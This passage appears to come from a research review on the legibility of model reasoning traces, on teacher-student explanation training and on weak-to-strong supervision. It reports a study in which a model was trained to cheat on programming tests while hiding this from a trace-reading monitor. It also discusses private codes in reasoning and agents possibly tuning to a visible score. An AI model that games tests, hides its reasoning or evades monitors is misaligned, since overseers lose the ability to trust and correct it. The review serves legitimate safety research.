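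The listener in this reward is still the model, so the model could also earn the reward by using a private code. The researchers therefore penalised the model if a trace led to different outputs than it had before this training. Like adding a fixed listener, this discourages the model from giving old words new meanings.

On the science questions, the training recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered 24% and kept 73%. Rewarding length alone was competitive in this experiment, which suggests that the main problem with the shortened traces was missing steps.

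Length mattered much less when a model had learned to hide its cheating. Anwar and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its traces. In the version they tried to repair, 86% of the programs cheated, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those. After training with the new reward, 27% cheated, and the monitor caught 37% of those with few false alarms. Rewarding length alone made the traces about as long as the new reward did, but the monitor caught only 4% of the programs that cheated.

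### Longer training

Evidence about longer training for correct answers is thinner and more mixed. Pal and colleagues trained two small models this way on the medical calculations. After the training, other models that read their traces agreed with each other more often, with agreement rising from 11% to 39% for the first model's traces and from 25% to 46% for the second's. The readers' accuracy rose from 25% to 44% with the second model's traces but did not improve with the first's. So this training can make traces more useful to other models, at least on one task and for models that start out poor at it.

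*Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that the effect could reverse at a much larger scale, as training moves models further from text that people wrote. A comment on the blog post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* gives an example from OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter thinks this is drift rather than an efficient code, which would have little reason to repeat a word. That is one person's guess about one model, but the distinction matters when choosing a training penalty. A penalty on drift from the starting model could discourage odd wording, while a length penalty might remove the repetition along with steps that readers need.

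Developers could watch for both problems by comparing how saved copies of the model reason about the same questions. If the reasoning becomes less helpful on average to a fixed weak reader while a strong rater still gives it high legibility scores, the model is probably leaving out steps. If the legibility scores also fall, its wording has probably become strange as well.

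## Teaching and supervising across a capability gap

A weak model that continues a reasoning trace needs it only for the problem at hand, while a student has to solve new problems later without the explanations. Developers already train students this way in distillation, where they fine-tune a small model on a larger one's reasoning traces. They usually haven't trained the larger model to explain, so its traces may suit the student badly.

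### Fitting explanations by prompt

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, tried to tailor explanations to a student model without training the teacher. The student, Flan-T5-Large, answered 58% of yes-or-no questions correctly when it wrote its own explanations, and 63% when it read explanations from the larger Flan-T5-XL. Explanations written by people helped more. The larger model's accuracy fell when it read the smaller model's explanations.

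The teacher could adapt by choosing which questions to explain. It predicted the student's confidence in the right answer with and without an explanation, then explained the questions where the predicted increase was largest. Explaining 40% of the questions this way raised the student's accuracy to 71%, higher than explaining all of them did. Part of that improvement probably came from withholding bad explanations, since the teacher had the right answers when it chose.

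The teacher could also adapt its wording to the student. Saha and colleagues tested this by prompting the teacher with human explanations that had corrected this student's mistakes. When LLaMA-65B taught the much smaller LLaMA-7B, accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher than with random human explanations in the prompt, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.09). So there was good evidence that choosing when to explain helps, but little evidence that tailoring the explanation does.

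### A reward for what the student understands

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained the teacher itself. The teacher, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, sees a maths or programming problem with its solution and writes an explanation that connects the two. A frozen student model of the same size then reads the explanation. The reward is

reward = understanding − 3 × surprise

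understanding = average log p + 0.01 × lowest log p

surprise = average KL(teacher ‖ student) + 0.01 × highest KL(teacher ‖ student)

In the understanding term, p is the student's probability for each token of the correct solution, given the question and the explanation. The surprise term compares the teacher's next-token probabilities with the student's at each token of the explanation. The teacher has seen the solution and the student hasn't, so surprise is high wherever the explanation includes a step that only someone who knew the answer would take.

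Here is an invented example, leaving out the two small terms:

| Explanation | Understanding | Surprise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies out the solution | −0.05 | 0.9 | −2.75 |
| Works towards it in steps | −0.20 | 0.2 | −0.80 |

An explanation that repeats the solution makes the solution easiest to predict, so it would score highest without the surprise term. When Cetin and colleagues removed that term, the teacher learned to repeat the solution. Students fine-tuned on its output averaged 34.1% on three tests, down from 39.2% before any training.

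The small terms stop the teacher from masking one difficult leap with many easy words. Without them, the explanations became almost twice as long as traces from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, and repeated many steps. Students still learned from them, but slightly less.

The table compares students trained on the full teacher's explanations with students trained on R1's traces, which another group had cleaned up. Each score is an average over two sets of competition maths problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

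| Student and number of examples | Before training | R1's traces | Trained teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1,000 | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7B, 17,000 | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32B, 1,000 | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32B, 17,000 | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The leads with 17,000 examples are fragile. One of the maths tests has only 30 problems, and one more correct answer on it accounts for most of the 32B student's final lead. The advantage is clearer for both student sizes with 1,000 examples. Explanations fitted to a 7B student therefore also worked for a much larger one, at least within the same model family.

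This teacher was no more capable than its students. Its advantage was access to the solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a teacher reasons far better than its listener. The student was also frozen, so the reward measures how well it reads an explanation rather than how much it learns from one. To check that reading predicts learning, the researchers generated 16 explanations per problem, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. The ranking correlated with the students' results at above 0.89.

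Later work rewards the teacher directly for the student's gain. In *Sherpa* (2026), a teacher tutors a student over several turns, and the reward is the student's accuracy with the tutoring dialogue minus its accuracy without it. The student attempts the same problem it was tutored on, so a reward like this needs some safeguard against a teacher that gives the answer away. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) concludes that rewarding learning is right but insufficient, because how researchers measure learning determines whether the reward favours teaching the student or telling it the answer.

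### Long traces and small students

R1's traces were long, and long traces don't suit every student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. In one comparison, the solutions were either long traces from a reasoning model or short ones from an ordinary model of the same size. In the other, they came from a teacher with 72 billion parameters or one with 3 billion. These are the average scores on five maths tests for some of the Qwen2.5 students:

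| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| 1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| 3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| 32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Students up to 3B did better with short traces, and larger ones with long traces. The Llama students followed the same pattern. The size of the teacher mattered less for the small students, though the very smallest did better with the small teacher.

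This seems to contradict the finding that weak models got more help from longer traces when continuing someone else's reasoning, but a student has to learn to produce such reasoning itself, which is harder than following it. Li and colleagues found that training on long traces, or on a large teacher's traces, mainly changed how readily the student used words such as "wait" and "But". A small student may pick up the habit of second-guessing itself without the ability to do it usefully.

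Missing knowledge probably contributes as well, since a 1.5B model specialised in maths lost much less from long traces than a general model of the same size. Mixing long and short traces also helped the 3B student, which scored 45.9% when a fifth of its examples were long, better than with either kind alone.

A correct trace can be hard for a student to learn from just because it is unlike anything the student would have written. *PIVOT* (2026) describes this problem and the weakness of one common remedy, in which the teacher writes the opening and the student finishes. The student learns to continue from a good opening but not necessarily to write one. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reverses the order and trains the teacher to continue the student's own partial reasoning to a correct answer. The explanation then fits both the student's style and the point the student has reached.

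### Whether people benefit too

Like a drift penalty, a penalty on text that a student model finds improbable should give people some protection against private codes. But the student model used in Cetin and colleagues' reward had also been fine-tuned on R1's traces, so it would assign high probability to R1's habits, including ones that people find tiresome.

One of their examples is a program that works out how many sheets of paper a document needs when each sheet holds two pages. The trained teacher's explanation tries several page counts, doubts a correct calculation ("Wait, no"), checks it again and settles on the formula. The teacher without the surprise penalty copied the finished solution, which has headings and a sentence on why adding 1 before halving rounds the answer up. Someone who wanted to understand the formula would probably prefer the copy, even though students trained on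 such copies got worse. One example can't establish a trend, but it shows why measuring a student's progress is a poor substitute for asking readers which explanation they prefer.

The experiments by Cetin, Saha and Li and their colleagues all used models as students. *The Assistance Dilemma* also trained its tutors with a frozen language model as the student. It acknowledges that such a student lacks a person's limited working memory, emotions and typical misconceptions, and warns that a tutor may overfit to the mistakes of one frozen student. It is therefore still unknown whether explanations fitted by these methods are clearer to people. A direct test would have people study either fitted explanations or plain solutions, then solve new problems alone.

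### Weak supervisors and strong students

The gap runs the other way when people supervise a model that is more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with a small model in the human role. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers to half of a dataset and had it label the other half. A much larger model from the GPT-4 family then trained on those labels, mistakes included. To find out what the large model could have achieved, they trained another copy on correct answers. They measured success as

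performance gap recovered (PGR) = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0. Because the measure is relative, a student that scores 89% also gets 0.5 if its supervisor scores 88% and the copy 90%, although it beats its supervisor by only one point.

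Students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap was small |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

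On the language and chess tasks, students closed more of the gap when they had better supervisors. In chess, though, a larger student closed a smaller share of the gap with the same supervisor. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped in chess, but it helped little on the language tasks and not at all on the preference task.

The poor result on preferences is the most worrying for anyone who trains models on human feedback, because reward models learn from this kind of comparison. Burns and colleagues did not test what happens when another model then trains against the reward model, as in the experiments where trained models misled hurried evaluators.

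### Labels as cues

A yes-or-no label contains far too little information to teach a model to understand a passage or a program. Burns and colleagues argue that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and that the labels only indicate which part of it to use.

On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as with full fine-tuning, so they must already have had most of the ability the task required. Probes trained on the strong model's activations, using correct answers, were right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had evidently made the right distinction easier to find in the model's activations.

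The most successful method for the language questions takes the idea further by letting the student overrule its supervisor. The student trains towards

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30%, but the student leans towards "yes", which counts as 1. With α = 0.75, the largest value the researchers used, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%. Training on these targets raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and largest student. For smaller students, whose own verdicts were presumably less reliable, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

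### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student trained to match its supervisor may also copy the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some mistakes. When the capability gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language questions, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers.

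Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. That is encouraging only if the mistakes are hard for a strong model to predict. Models learn from so much human writing that a future model might predict human errors very well and tell its supervisors what they would have said. The researchers acknowledge that the errors of their small supervisor models are a poor test of this. Their tasks also resemble material in the training data, which may have made the knowledge unusually easy to draw out. To check whether this second problem explained the results, they used an old image classifier to supervise vision models that had never seen any labels, and the students still did much better than their supervisor.

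Theorists have since tried to explain which errors carry over. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories assume that the student has greater capacity, that its training constrains it more heavily, or that training stops early. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes that a student inherits only the errors it can represent, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one for a given student. A designer choosing between supervisors should therefore compare the students they produce, if there are enough correct answers to test them against.

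### Weak-to-strong training in 2026

In most of this work, a gap remains between weak labels and correct ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to close this gap by learning which labels to trust, because confidently wrong labels do great damage when the student is given unfamiliar kinds of data. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes the difference between a better and a worse weak model and applies it to the strong one. The student doesn't imitate the weak model, because imitation can reduce its general ability.

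In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a 4-billion-parameter model with labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Two of the human researchers had spent a week tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on people's preferences between chat replies. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days.

The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the PGR each time, so some of that 0.97 may reflect tuning to the test. They also needed a score based on correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on new maths tasks and 0.47 on new programming tasks. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production system, the gain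 was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

Several of the agents' methods fit the view of labels as cues. One kept only the half of the labels that best matched how the strong model already grouped the examples. Another estimated when the weak labels were reliable and used the strong model's own judgement when they were not. A method that relied heavily on that judgement worked in maths but lowered performance in programming, where the strong model's unaided answers were much worse.

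### From labels to explanations

The supervisor in these experiments is not trained to suit the student, so the experiments provide no evidence about how a strong listener changes a speaker's wording. The labels also contain no reasoning, so they can't show whether a speaker would omit steps or misstate how it reached an answer. A student that recovers the whole performance gap could still be unable to explain its answers, or could explain them falsely.

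The experiments do show how much a strong student can achieve with a poor message. If a designer scores explanations by a student's later results, a capable student may do well because the accompanying answers helped it use abilities it already had. The designer could check for this by training a second copy of the student on the answers alone. Saha and colleagues made a similar comparison by adding solved examples to a student's prompt. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 59% when the examples had only answers, and to 61.6% when they also had the teacher's explanations. Without that comparison, a designer would have credited the explanations with the whole 6.6-point gain, although most of it came from the answers.
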